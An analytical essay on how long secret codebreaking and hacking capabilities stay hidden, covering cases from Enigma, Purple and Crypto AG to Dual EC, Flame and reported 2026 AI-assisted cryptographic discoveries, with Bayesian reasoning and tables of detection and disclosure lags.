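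DES's lookup tables are meant to destroy such patterns but do so unevenly. For one input difference, the first table produces a particular output difference in 16 of 64 possible cases, whereas an even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give four. An attacker who can get the cipher's owner to encrypt many chosen pairs of messages can guess part of the key and count how often the expected difference appears. The right guess produces it more often than the wrong ones.

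Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented differential cryptanalysis in 1990. By 1992 they had a theoretical attack on full DES that needed about 140 trillion chosen messages. Several other ciphers were far weaker against the technique. Biham and Shamir also noticed that most changes to DES's tables made the cipher easier to break, which suggested that its designers had known about the technique. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers at IBM, confirmed this in 1994. His team had known of it in 1974 and kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

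The evidence had been public since the government published DES. A state that protects its own systems against a secret attack may leave clues in the protection, although outsiders can seldom interpret them until they discover the attack themselves. This happened again with SHA, a government standard for computing a short fingerprint of any file. In 1995 the NSA made a small change to the two-year-old standard to correct a flaw that it would not describe. In 1998 Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on the original version that the NSA's change had made much less effective against the revised one.

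### Dual EC: a planted weakness

Dual EC was a formula for generating the random numbers that computers need to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys and read the messages. NIST, the US standards agency, included the formula in a standard in 2006, and the NSA had been its main promoter.

The formula uses points on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a rule for adding two points to get a third, and multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. Multiplying is quick, but with large numbers, working backwards to find the multiplier is extremely hard.

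The standard fixed two points, P and Q, without explaining where they came from. At each step the generator holds a secret number, s, and does two things:

- It calculates sQ and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate.
- It calculates sP and keeps the horizontal coordinate as its next secret number.

Whoever chose the points could know a number e such that P = eQ, since they could easily choose e first and calculate one point from the other. That person could take the generator's output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits, and recover sQ. Multiplying by e gives e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, which contains the generator's next secret number. The person could then calculate everything the generator will produce, which nobody without e can do.

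Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the problem in a short conference talk in August 2007. They could show that such a number existed but not that anybody had it. In September 2013, newspapers citing the Snowden documents reported that the NSA had deliberately put the weakness there. NIST promptly advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, treats the NSA's responsibility as settled, and few specialists would disagree, although the number e has never been made public.

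The warning came about a year after the standard, and the reports came six years later. During those six years, a careful foreign government could have avoided Dual EC but could not have proved that the United States had done anything wrong.

Juniper, an American network equipment maker, used Dual EC in its firewalls with a different Q. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. Outside researchers compared old and new versions and found that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. Whoever chose the new Q could probably decrypt traffic that customers thought was private. Juniper had meant to scramble Dual EC's output with a second generator, but a programming error skipped that step. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators had linked the change to a Chinese hacking group. If so, one state exploited a weakness planted by another for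 about three years.

Suspicious constants can also be innocent. NIST's standard elliptic curves, published in 2000, were generated from unexplained starting values that the NSA had supplied, and some cryptographers feared a backdoor like the one in Dual EC. Valsorda (2026) reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that in October 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the values to an ordinary random number function, run in 1997–98 with the time of day as its input. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, checked the result by rewriting the procedure. The procedure yields about twice as many acceptable values as NIST published, and nobody has explained why the others are missing. Still, it is now hard to believe that the NSA hand-picked the values to create weak curves.

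### An unpublished method inside Flame

One method came to light because its owner had used it. In May 2012, Kaspersky and others described Flame, a spying program found mainly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It could spread by posing as an official Windows update, which required a valid digital signature from Microsoft.

Microsoft signed a file's fingerprint rather than the file itself, and one of its licensing systems still computed fingerprints with MD5, an old formula. The attackers prepared two certificates with the same fingerprint, a harmless one for Microsoft to sign and another that could approve software. They then copied the signature from the first to the second.

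In 2004, researchers published ways to make two files share an MD5 fingerprint, and more flexible methods followed from 2007. In June 2012, Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, found that Flame's certificate came from an unpublished variant of these methods. He had only one of the two certificates, but the method leaves characteristic patterns of differences between them, and these were enough to reconstruct what the other must have contained.

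The certificate dates from February 2010, so the method stayed hidden for at least two years and four months. The *Washington Post* later reported, citing officials, that the United States and Israel had developed Flame. If the method's owners had used it only on recorded messages at home, Stevens would have had nothing to examine.

| Method | Known in secret by | Independent publication | Exposure | Lag to rediscovery | Lag to exposure |
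| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The idea of public keys | January 1970 | November 1976 | December 1997 | Almost 7 years | Almost 28 years |
| RSA formula (Cocks's version) | November 1973 | 1977 | December 1997 | About 4 years | 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | 16 years | 20 years |
| Dual EC weakness | 2006 | August 2007 | September 2013 | About 1 year | About 7 years |
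| Flame's MD5 variant | February 2010 | None | June 2012 | None | More than 2 years |

Rediscovery took anywhere from one year to 16, too wide a range to support a forecast. The number of people looking must explain part of the variation. Few academics worked on ciphers in the 1970s, whereas specialists all over the world examined a new American standard in 2006. The table omits methods that nobody has rediscovered or admitted to, so the true range could be wider.

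### The discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

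The timing caused confusion because two days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the undisclosed finding concerned other algorithms, which were already in use. He told journalists, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of the finding from its American partner through classified channels.

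Two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, then said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

#### What outsiders infer

Most of the guesswork starts from the NSA's guidance, which told operators to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists. The only elliptic curves on those lists were two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The lists left out P-256, a curve from the 2000 standard that protects much of the internet. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that curves using 256-bit numbers are probably much weaker than people thought. It also infers that RSA may be unaffected, since the NSA still recommends it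 as a stopgap. Valsorda expects the attack to run on ordinary computers. A quantum method would hardly be urgent without a breakthrough in building quantum computers, and the agencies mentioned none.

In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) reads the guidance the same way and adds that a reliable source called P-256 "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any cipher weaker than its designers intended, including ones nobody can yet break in practice.

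The inference is plausible but far from certain. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) notes that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so one it leaves out is not necessarily insecure. The guidance does not describe any of the algorithms as weakened. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. His advice may have been mere caution, but it contradicts the more reassuring reading. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) points out that no public paper describes the weakness.

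The most specific account is a rumour reported in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026). An elliptic-curve key is a secret multiplier, and the best published attack on an N-bit key takes about 2^(N/2) steps. Cook has heard that a new method cuts this to 2^(N/3). For a 256-bit key, the exponent would fall from 128 to about 85, reducing the work by a factor of seven trillion. Cook puts the energy cost of one attack at very roughly $100 million, with estimates from $10 million to $1 billion. A large state might pay that for an exceptional target, but almost nobody else would, which fits Whitehouse's remark that the threat would remain "the domain of national security".

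#### Whether the NSA already knew

Wang (2026) argues in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the AI companies found an attack the NSA already knew. In 2015 the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list and required P-384, which has a nominal strength of 192 bits. Yet it accepted RSA keys with only 128 bits of strength. It also told suppliers that had not yet switched to elliptic curves to save their money and wait for post-quantum methods. Wang asks how the NSA could be confident, weeks after a surprising discovery, that P-384 would remain secure.

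The rumoured attack would explain the 2015 list because it would cut P-384's strength to 384 ÷ 3 = 128 bits, exactly the level the NSA accepted for RSA. But this match is weaker evidence for the attack than it looks, because people who had studied the NSA's lists may have shaped the rumour.

There are also innocent explanations. The NSA's previous list had allowed P-256 for secret material but required P-384 for top secret, and the 2015 list set a single standard for both. The NSA said it discouraged investment in elliptic curves because it expected quantum computers to arrive, and kept RSA because old systems were lasting longer than planned. Wang finds another clue in the NSA's past opposition to combining elliptic curves with post-quantum methods. Valsorda thinks the agency's sudden acceptance of such combinations supports its original explanation for opposing them, that it wanted simpler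 systems.

Whitehouse's word "new" counts only slightly against Wang's theory, because the NCSC heard about the discovery from the Americans and Whitehouse, when asked who had made it, referred the question to the NSA. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) says that only people with access to classified information can settle the question. A state's own standards can contain real clues to what it knows, as the DES tables did, but outsiders can also easily find clues that aren't there, as the innocent starting values of the NIST curves show. Wang's case seems worth taking seriously, but it is unproven. If it is right, the NSA had the attack for at least 11 years before anyone rediscovered it.

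### Public records as a lower bound

A well-equipped state can do at least as much as the best published result. For RSA, the usual measure is the largest challenge number that anyone has publicly factored into its two primes. The record took ten years to rise from 768 bits to 795. It reached 829 bits in 2020 and stayed there until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

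| Date | Size of number | Who factored it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2009 | 768 bits | Thorsten Kleinjung and colleagues |
| December 2019 | 795 bits | Fabrice Boudot and colleagues |
| February 2020 | 829 bits | Fabrice Boudot and colleagues |
| 3 September 2026 | 862 bits | Eric Lu of Cognition, with the AI agent Devin |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 bits | Stephen Weis of Anthropic, with Claude |

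According to the same report, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys, which some older systems still use, are now vulnerable to many organisations with large collections of such chips.

A rival should therefore assume that any major intelligence service can do at least this much. The public records don't show how much more it can do. An agency might have adapted the same open-source software in secret years earlier, and the public record would still have stood at 829 bits.

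### Faster rediscovery, less publication

AI probably shortens the time to rediscovery. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in recent months, and other companies' models are not far behind. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that some experts put the best Chinese models about 90 days behind the leading American ones. Schneier expects that stopping research at American companies will help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up.

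Ninety days is an uncertain guide to when a Chinese laboratory would find the same weakness. The American companies used unreleased models, which may be further ahead than that, and a laboratory also has to choose the right problem. The list in the NSA's guidance has made that choice easier by pointing researchers towards 256-bit elliptic curves, much as a vague warning about a software flaw can help an AI agent find it. The agency could not warn people about weak ciphers without also giving rivals some help, but saying nothing would have left people relying on those ciphers.

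AI companies are publishing less. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic reportedly paused in October, well before the public warning. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for such work and let the agency see important findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to make these decisions.

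Critics doubt that the rules would work. Many of the companies' researchers are foreigners who could not easily get American clearances, and laboratories abroad would continue the research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI cite a similar argument from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a strong objection to the idea that secrecy can keep a method from rivals, but it doesn't show that the public will hear about the method.

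Diffie and Hellman published their discovery, as did Biham and Shamir, because academics build careers on publishing. A company that reports to its government first may never publish, and a Chinese laboratory that made the same discovery could be under similar pressure to keep it secret. Both states would then have the method, and neither would know that the other had it. Rediscovery would be quicker than it was in the 1970s, but states would no longer learn of it from published papers.

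Even basic dates are now harder to obtain. Historians could calculate the lags for GCHQ's discoveries because the agency eventually released Ellis's and Cocks's papers. The companies are withholding the starting date for the 2026 discoveries, and the NSA has not said whether it has an earlier one.

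## Warnings that were explained away

Evidence of a secret capability is useful only if the victim believes it. In the following three cases, the victims mostly kept using their equipment despite the evidence against it. Germany found signs in 1939 that foreigners could read its Enigma messages. Japan received an accurate warning about its diplomatic cipher in 1941. Newspapers reported on the rigged machines of Crypto AG, a Swiss company, about 25 years before the full story came out.

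### The German inquiries into Enigma

An Enigma machine scrambled each letter with rotating wheels and a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters. Operators set both from a printed list of keys. The Germans knew that an enemy who captured a list could read their messages until it expired. They were much slower to accept that codebreakers could work out the keys from the messages themselves, as Polish mathematicians had done since the early 1930s. The British later used machines called Bombes, which took a phrase likely to be in a message and ruled out settings that could not have turned it into the intercepted text.

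The first inquiry followed the conquest of Poland. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, which the NSA declassified in 2007, reports that the Germans found their own messages, deciphered, among captured Polish papers, and learned that two mathematics students had received unusually large salaries. But the leading mathematicians had escaped, and the officers the Germans questioned were too senior to explain the method.

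German experts found that operators created a real weakness by enciphering each message's starting position twice. They doubted that the Poles had exploited it, because that would have required a special machine or lengthy work on punched-card equipment. They changed the procedure anyway, increased the number of plugboard pairs from six to ten, and stopped investigating.

In September 1941 a British submarine surprised U-boats at a remote meeting place in the Cape Verde Islands. The German navy reviewed its ciphers the next month and found no problems (Mulligan, *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941*, 1985).

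On 10 August 1943, Germany received a more specific warning that a Swiss-American in the US Navy Department had revealed that the Allies had been deciphering orders to U-boats for several months. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States* (2014), which reproduces the report, leaves open whether the source was a German agent or had merely talked to Swiss officials. The report was consistent with events at sea, since Allied forces had appeared at every U-boat rendezvous between 3 and 11 August, according to Meyer. The naval staff called the report "very improbable" in its war diary but ordered a careful check.

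The navy's security experts ruled out the possibility that the Allies were reading its messages continuously, and supposed that the Allies might have taken keys from a sunken U-boat. Their remedy was a keyword. Each crew took a word from a sealed envelope and shifted every setting on the list by amounts that depended on the word's letters. An enemy with a captured list would then have had to try eight wheel orders and 26 plugboard settings, compared with 336 wheel orders and about 140 trillion plugboard settings without the list. The keyword did little to hinder the Allies, because they were working out the keys without a list.

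The worst scare came in March 1944, after the Allies sank two German supply ships in the Indian Ocean within about a month. A U-boat captain who saw the second ship sink radioed that the supply meetings had presumably been compromised systematically. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a chapter of a US Navy history, describes the response. Headquarters sent out special settings based on crew members' names, which again protected against captured keys but not against codebreaking. An exhaustive investigation then apparently concluded that the Allies could have found the ships by direction finding, which locates a radio by taking bearings on its signal.

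That explanation was hard to rule out. In late March, German codebreakers read an American estimate of the position of the submarine U-843. The estimate was too accurate to have come from any sighting the captain knew of. The Americans had taken it from a deciphered German message, but the captain had also used his radio six days earlier, and a good bearing on that transmission could have produced the same estimate.

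Late in 1944 a young naval analyst, Hans-Joachim Frowein, showed that codebreakers could solve the U-boats' Enigma if they correctly guessed a short stretch of text (25 or 50 letters, depending on the account). The navy decorated him and ordered new Enigma wheels, but it was too late to make a difference.

### Why the inquiries cleared Enigma

Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence*, blames the German organisations more than the Enigma machine. They trusted its huge number of possible settings, coordinated poorly, and were reluctant to admit mistakes or ask for help. The number of settings is reassuring only if a codebreaker has to try them one by one, and the Allies' Bombe codebreaking machines did not have to. In *Search for Security*, she adds that the naval investigators used flawed methods and preferred to attribute Allied successes to agents and superior radar. Thimbleby suggests confirmation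 bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, as an explanation.

Meyer describes how the Germans discounted or missed these warnings. Wilhelm Fenner, a senior armed forces codebreaker, had helped develop the plugboard and doubted that the Poles had done much. He never saw the captured Polish papers because he was on bad terms with the army officer who held them. The codebreaking bureaus could not monitor real German traffic, so they tested Enigma as if operators followed the manual and missed the operators' bad habits. The navy apparently did not know about the Polish evidence, and the armed forces' cipher bureau did not know about the 1943 warning.

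The Allies' cover stories reinforced explanations the Germans already favoured. Ratcliff writes that Allied commanders could act on deciphered messages only if a second source, such as a prisoner or a direction-finding bearing, could account for what they knew. Meyer notes that the Allies did not always follow this rule at U-boat rendezvous.

Allied radar really was improving, which made these stories more convincing. Karl Dönitz, the U-boats' commander, attributed nearly all Allied knowledge of their positions to "extensive use of airborne radar" in a war diary entry quoted by Weapons and Warfare. The US Navy's *Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* reports that in the summer of 1943 the Germans became obsessed with the idea that the U-boats' own radar-warning receivers were giving them away.

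Meyer thinks the Germans suspected more than they later admitted. By 1944 army analysts thought that codebreakers with enough machinery could read some Enigma traffic, and all the services were tightening their procedures. Meyer's view deserves some weight, because wartime records are better evidence than defeated officers' recollections. But most of the tighter procedures are consistent with a fear that keys had been captured or betrayed. Because the Germans never made the simple changes that would have shut the Allies out, Meyer himself concludes that they apparently never discovered the truth.

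Some former German officers still did not believe 25 years after the war that the Allies had read Enigma. Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, B-Dienst, wrote in 1970 that the Allies would have boasted of such a triumph, and that his codebreakers would have seen signs of it in Allied messages. *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* notes that Malcolm Muggeridge's memoirs mentioned the secret in 1973. F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* made it widely known in 1974, 34 years after the British first read Enigma.

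### How a cover story weakens the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a cover story can achieve. Suppose a navy thinks there is a 5% chance that the enemy has broken its cipher, which is odds of 1 to 19. It expects to lose 60% of its convoys if the enemy is reading the cipher and 20% if not. When it loses a convoy, it should update as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a loss if the cipher is broken ÷ chance of a loss if it is secure)

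The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 60 ÷ 20 = 3. One loss moves the odds from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. To be 90% sure, the navy needs odds of 9 to 1, which is 171 times the starting odds. Four losses in a row multiply the odds by 81 and five by 243, so the navy needs five.

If the enemy flies a plane over each convoy before attacking, the navy may decide that air patrols have become so good that it would lose half its convoys even with a perfect cipher. The likelihood ratio then drops to 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, and the navy needs 29 losses in a row.

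| Losses the navy expects with a secure cipher | Likelihood ratio | Losses in a row to reach 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6 | 3 |
| 20% | 3 | 5 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 13 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 29 |
| 60% | 1 | Never |

The number of losses needed to convince a navy that its cipher has been broken also depends on how likely it thought that was at the start. If each loss is three times as likely when the cipher is broken as when it is secure, a navy that started with a one-in-a-million estimate would need 15 losses.

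Convoys that arrive safely also count as evidence. According to the US Navy history, Allied forces disturbed 21 of 48 major U-boat meetings between September 1943 and March 1944. If each meeting is treated like a convoy in the example, this record would make a navy deeply suspicious or reassure it, depending on how often it expects trouble with a secure cipher. A navy that expects trouble 20% of the time should triple its odds that the cipher is broken after each disturbed meeting and halve them after each quiet one, which raises its belief from 5% to about 80%. A navy that expects trouble half the time should multiply the odds by 1.2 and 0.8 instead, which lowers its belief from 5% to 0.6%.

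This also helps explain why two sinkings caused more alarm than months of disturbed meetings. The American analysts thought the Germans were ready to believe in Allied patrols almost anywhere except the southern Indian Ocean. If a ship there had only a 5% chance of being caught when the cipher was secure, each sinking would multiply the odds that the cipher was broken by 12, and two sinkings would raise the probability from 5% to 88%.

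The calculation treats each incident as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it may be. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the enemy has a secret radar that finds convoys as well as a broken cipher would. The radar would explain every loss equally well, so no number of losses can raise belief in a broken cipher above about 34%. The navy needs a different kind of evidence, such as an agent's report or a test. It could announce a fictitious meeting in the suspect cipher and see whether enemy forces appear.

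### Japan and the German warning

On 3 May 1941 Hiroshi Oshima, Japan's ambassador in Berlin, passed on a warning from Heinrich Stahmer, a German diplomat. Stahmer said German intelligence had established fairly reliably that the United States was reading the messages of Kichisaburo Nomura, Japan's ambassador in Washington. The warning was correct. American codebreakers had solved Purple, Japan's main diplomatic cipher machine, in 1940, according to *Baron Oshima's Contributions*.

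Two days later, in a message the NSA has since released, Tokyo told Nomura it was "almost certain" that the Americans were reading his coded messages, and asked whether he had any suspicions. Nomura replied that the custodians of his codes took the strictest precautions, and asked for specific examples. Yosuke Matsuoka, the foreign minister, answered on 7 May that the Germans refused to say how they knew. On 20 May Nomura reported that he had discovered the Americans were reading some Japanese codes, though he did not know which. He said he would send his explanation of how he found out by courier or another safe route.

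All five messages were sent in Purple, so the Americans could follow the inquiry into their own codebreaking. Nomura took care to protect his source but reported the discovery in a cipher he had reason to suspect.

Japanese officials seem to have worried mainly about somebody copying their codes. *Chinese Ambassador to Germany* (2009), a repost of what appears to be an official American history, says that Matsuoka asked his representative in Singapore that month whether foreigners could have inspected a new code on its way there. Guarding the codes more closely would not have helped, because the Americans had worked out Purple from intercepted messages. Japan kept using Purple until 1945. In late 1943 Oshima, who had passed on the original warning, used it to send a long description of Germany's western defences, which reached General Eisenhower's headquarters, according to KAG News Station.

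Japan had some reason to doubt the warning, which named no cipher and gave no evidence. The Germans were protecting their source, and this made the warning easier to dismiss. But Oshima also reported, in a message that survives only in part, that Germany was reading Japanese messages too. That gave the warning some support, because if one foreign service could read them, another probably could.

### Crypto AG

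Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments that could not easily build their own. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with American intelligence in 1951 to limit which countries could buy his best models. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each owned half the company from 12 June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from 30 June 1994. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring note in *Operation Rubicon* that intermediaries hid the purchase even from the company's employees. Daily Sabah (2020) reports that the machines supplied roughly 40% of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed in the 1980s.

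A cipher machine of this kind combines the message with a long stream of apparently random characters, which in a good machine practically never repeats. The NSA helped design electronic models whose streams repeated soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The company sold secure versions to friendly governments and weakened ones to the rest. According to a secret CIA history, the flaws had to be undetectable by the usual statistical tests and look like a mistake if anybody found them.

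Customers had several reasons to be suspicious:

- In 1982 Argentina concluded that its Crypto machines had betrayed it during the Falklands War. The company sent an expert, who blamed an outdated voice scrambler and said the main machine was unbreakable. Argentina kept buying.
- In April 1986 President Reagan justified bombing Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin about an attack on a nightclub. Libya used Crypto machines, and Iran, another customer, became worried about its own.
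- In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto salesman, and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the operation, but after his release he began asking questions in public.
- In December 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged the machines, citing a record of an NSA cryptographer at a design meeting in 1975.

*Der Spiegel* published a similar account in 1996. Several countries, including Argentina and Saudi Arabia, suspended or cancelled contracts after the Buehler affair. Iran resumed buying almost immediately, according to the CIA history.

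Customers had some grounds for continuing to buy from the company. It was based in a neutral country, and most of its staff could sincerely deny the accusations because they did not know the truth. Reagan's speech showed that the Americans had read Libyan messages but not how, and a Swiss investigation prompted by Buehler's claims found no proof. A customer that wanted to switch also had to find a supplier it trusted more.

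The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's encryption machines, apparently because they suspected the company's Western ties. Dark Reading's *CIA's Secret Ownership of Crypto AG Enabled Extensive Espionage* lists India, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria and the Vatican among the buyers. Swiss intelligence learned in 1993 that foreign services owned the company, and kept it secret.

Proof came in February 2020, when *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation. According to Gizmodo, they drew on the CIA's 2004 history and a 2008 German oral history. A reader commenting on a ScienceBlogs report remarked that the story had been known since 1996. Counting from the purchase, the allegation took about 25 years to become public and the proof almost 50.

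### Was it reasonable to dismiss the warnings?

Replacing a cipher system is slow and expensive. Germany had probably built more than 30,000 standard Enigma machines, and a new design would have had to reach ships and front-line units in the middle of a war. Even the Allies took ten months to replace Naval Cypher No. 3 after the British discovered that Germany was reading it.

But a government should replace the cipher once the chance of a break, multiplied by the damage it would cause, exceeds the cost of replacement, even if it is not yet 90% sure. If replacement costs a tenth of the damage, any chance above 10% is enough, and the navy in the example would pass 10% after one loss.

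Germany also had cheaper options. Meyer describes an adjustable ring for Enigma's wheels that was ready for production in February 1943 and might have stopped the codebreaking. Officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure, and 12,000 of the rings were nearing completion when the war ended. Meanwhile, the services put a great deal of effort into keywords, special settings and extra key lists to protect against stolen keys, so cost was probably not the main obstacle to better security.

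Their first response was reasonable, because in 1940 they corrected the one weakness they had found. By August 1943 they had the Polish evidence, an agent's report and a run of disturbed meetings, and dismissing all of it is much harder to defend. Japan has less excuse for discussing the warning in Purple, because it could easily have conducted the whole inquiry by courier.

Some of Crypto AG's customers may have been right to keep their machines even if they suspected the truth. A government that mainly feared its neighbours could accept American eavesdropping as long as the neighbours couldn't read its messages. That reasoning does not apply to Iran, which had strong reasons to keep its messages from the United States.

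## How long capabilities stayed hidden

Britain took about six months to notice that Germany was reading the British convoy cipher, while governments bought Crypto AG's rigged machines for decades. The table compares these with 23 other cases. Lags are in years, counted from the capability's first known use, or from when it first existed if the date of first use is unknown. A question mark means the date is unknown, and "≤" marks an upper limit. "NSA" marks cases where a third-party service, rather than the target, noticed the capability.

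| Type | Capability | Exists | First use | Rival detects | Public | Route of discovery | Detection lag | Disclosure lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage | fast16 | 2005 | ? | ? | 2026 | Leak, then sample | ≤21 | 21 |
| Sabotage | Stuxnet | By 2007 | 2007 | ? | 2010 | Sample | ≤3 | 3 |
| Espionage | Equation Group | ? | 2001 | ? | 2015 | Sample | ≤14 | 14 |
| Espionage | Snake | 2004 | ? | Mid-2000s? | 2014 | Sample | 1–2? | 10 |
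| Espionage | Dark Hotel | ? | 2007 | 2011 (NSA) | 2014 | Tracking other hackers | 4 | 7 |
| Espionage | Nazar | ? | 2008 | 2013 (NSA) | 2020 | Tracking other hackers | 5 | 12 |
| Espionage | DarkUniverse | ? | 2009 | 2013 (NSA) | 2019 | Tracking other hackers | 4 | 10 |
| Espionage | CIA hacking tools | ? | 2011 | ? | 2017 | Leak | ≤6 | 6 |
| Espionage | EternalBlue | ? | 2012 | ? | 2017 | Leak | ≤5 | 5 |
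| Espionage | EpMe | 2013 | ? | 2014 | 2017 | Capture, then leak | 1 | 4 |
| Espionage | Operation Triangulation | ? | 2019 | 2023 | 2023 | Network traffic | 4 | 4 |
| Espionage | Volt Typhoon | ? | 2019 | 2023 | 2023 | Attacked networks | 4 | 4 |
| Espionage | SolarWinds | ? | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 | Odd login | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Espionage | National Time Service Center | ? | 2022 | ? | 2025 | Attacked computers | ≤3.5 | 3.5 |
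| Ciphers | Enigma, read by Britain | 1940 | 1940 | Never | 1974 | Memoir | None | 34 |
| Ciphers | Purple | 1940 | 1940 | Warned 1941 | – | Ally's warning | 1 (warning) | – |
| Ciphers | Naval Cypher No. 3 | 1942 | 1942 | 1942 | – | Intercepted messages | 0.5 | – |
| Ciphers | Venona | 1946 | 1946 | By 1949 | 1986 | Moles | ≤3 | 40 |
| Ciphers | Crypto AG | 1970 | 1970 | ? | 1995 | Press | ≤25 | 25 |
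| Ciphers | Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | ? | ? | 1994 | Rediscovery | ≤20 | 20 |
| Ciphers | Dual EC | 2006 | ? | ? | 2013 | Leak | ≤7 | 7 |
| Ciphers | Flame's MD5 method | 2010 | 2010 | ? | 2012 | Sample | ≤2.3 | 2.3 |
| Ciphers | Juniper's altered code | 2012 | ? | 2015 | 2015 | Manufacturer | 3 | 3 |
| Interception | Ivy Bells | 1971 | 1971 | 1980 | 1986 | Mole | 9 | 15 |
| Interception | PRISM | 2007 | 2007 | ? | 2013 | Leak | ≤6 | 6 |

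The public date is when people could first read what the capability did. For fast16 that is 2026, although its name leaked in 2017. For Crypto AG it is 1995, when a newspaper reported it, although proof came only in 2020. Purple and the convoy cipher have no public date here because the dates when their targets found out are known. GCHQ's public-key cryptography is not included because it protects messages rather than breaking them.

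| Type | Cases with a public date | Median disclosure lag | Range | Detection lags, where known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage | 2 | 12 | 3–21 | None known |
| Espionage | 12 | 5.5 | 0.75–14 | 0.75–5, median 4 |
| Ciphers | 7 | 20 | 2.3–40 | 0.5–3, and never for Enigma |
| Interception | 2 | 10.5 | 6–15 | 9 |

The medians for sabotage and interception are each based on only two cases. Codebreaking stayed secret from the public longest, as one would expect, since it leaves no trace on the victim's computers. But the four cipher cases with lags of 20 years or more all began before 1975, and the three that began after 2000 became public after two to seven years. The sample is too small to separate the effect of the type of capability from that of the period.

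Rivals learned of capabilities much sooner than the public did. Eleven cases have both a public date and a date by which a rival, another service or the affected company had noticed the capability. In these cases, the median detection lag is four years and the median disclosure lag is seven years. In four of the eleven, whoever found the capability announced it within months, so the two lags are almost the same. In the other seven, the median detection lag is still four years, but the median disclosure lag is ten.

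### Four studies of hidden flaws and intruders

Researchers have also measured how long large numbers of flaws and break-ins stayed hidden, with results ranging from days to years. The longest times come from a private stockpile. Ablon and a RAND colleague, Andy Bogart, obtained records, covering 2002 to 2016, of 207 exploits from one group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY. They think the collection resembles what a sophisticated state might hold. By March 2016 outsiders had exposed the flaws behind 75 of the exploits, and BUSBY had published eight itself. The flaws behind another 66 were still secret and present in current software. Most of the rest were in abandoned products, had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, or had an uncertain status.

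Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis so that they could include flaws that were still secret. Leaving those out would have underestimated how long flaws last. A flaw found in 2012 and still secret in 2016, for example, counts as having lasted at least four years. From 127 exploits, they estimated that a quarter become public within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years, and a quarter stay secret for more than 9.53 years. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84. Neither the type of flaw nor the affected system reliably predicted how long a flaw stayed secret.

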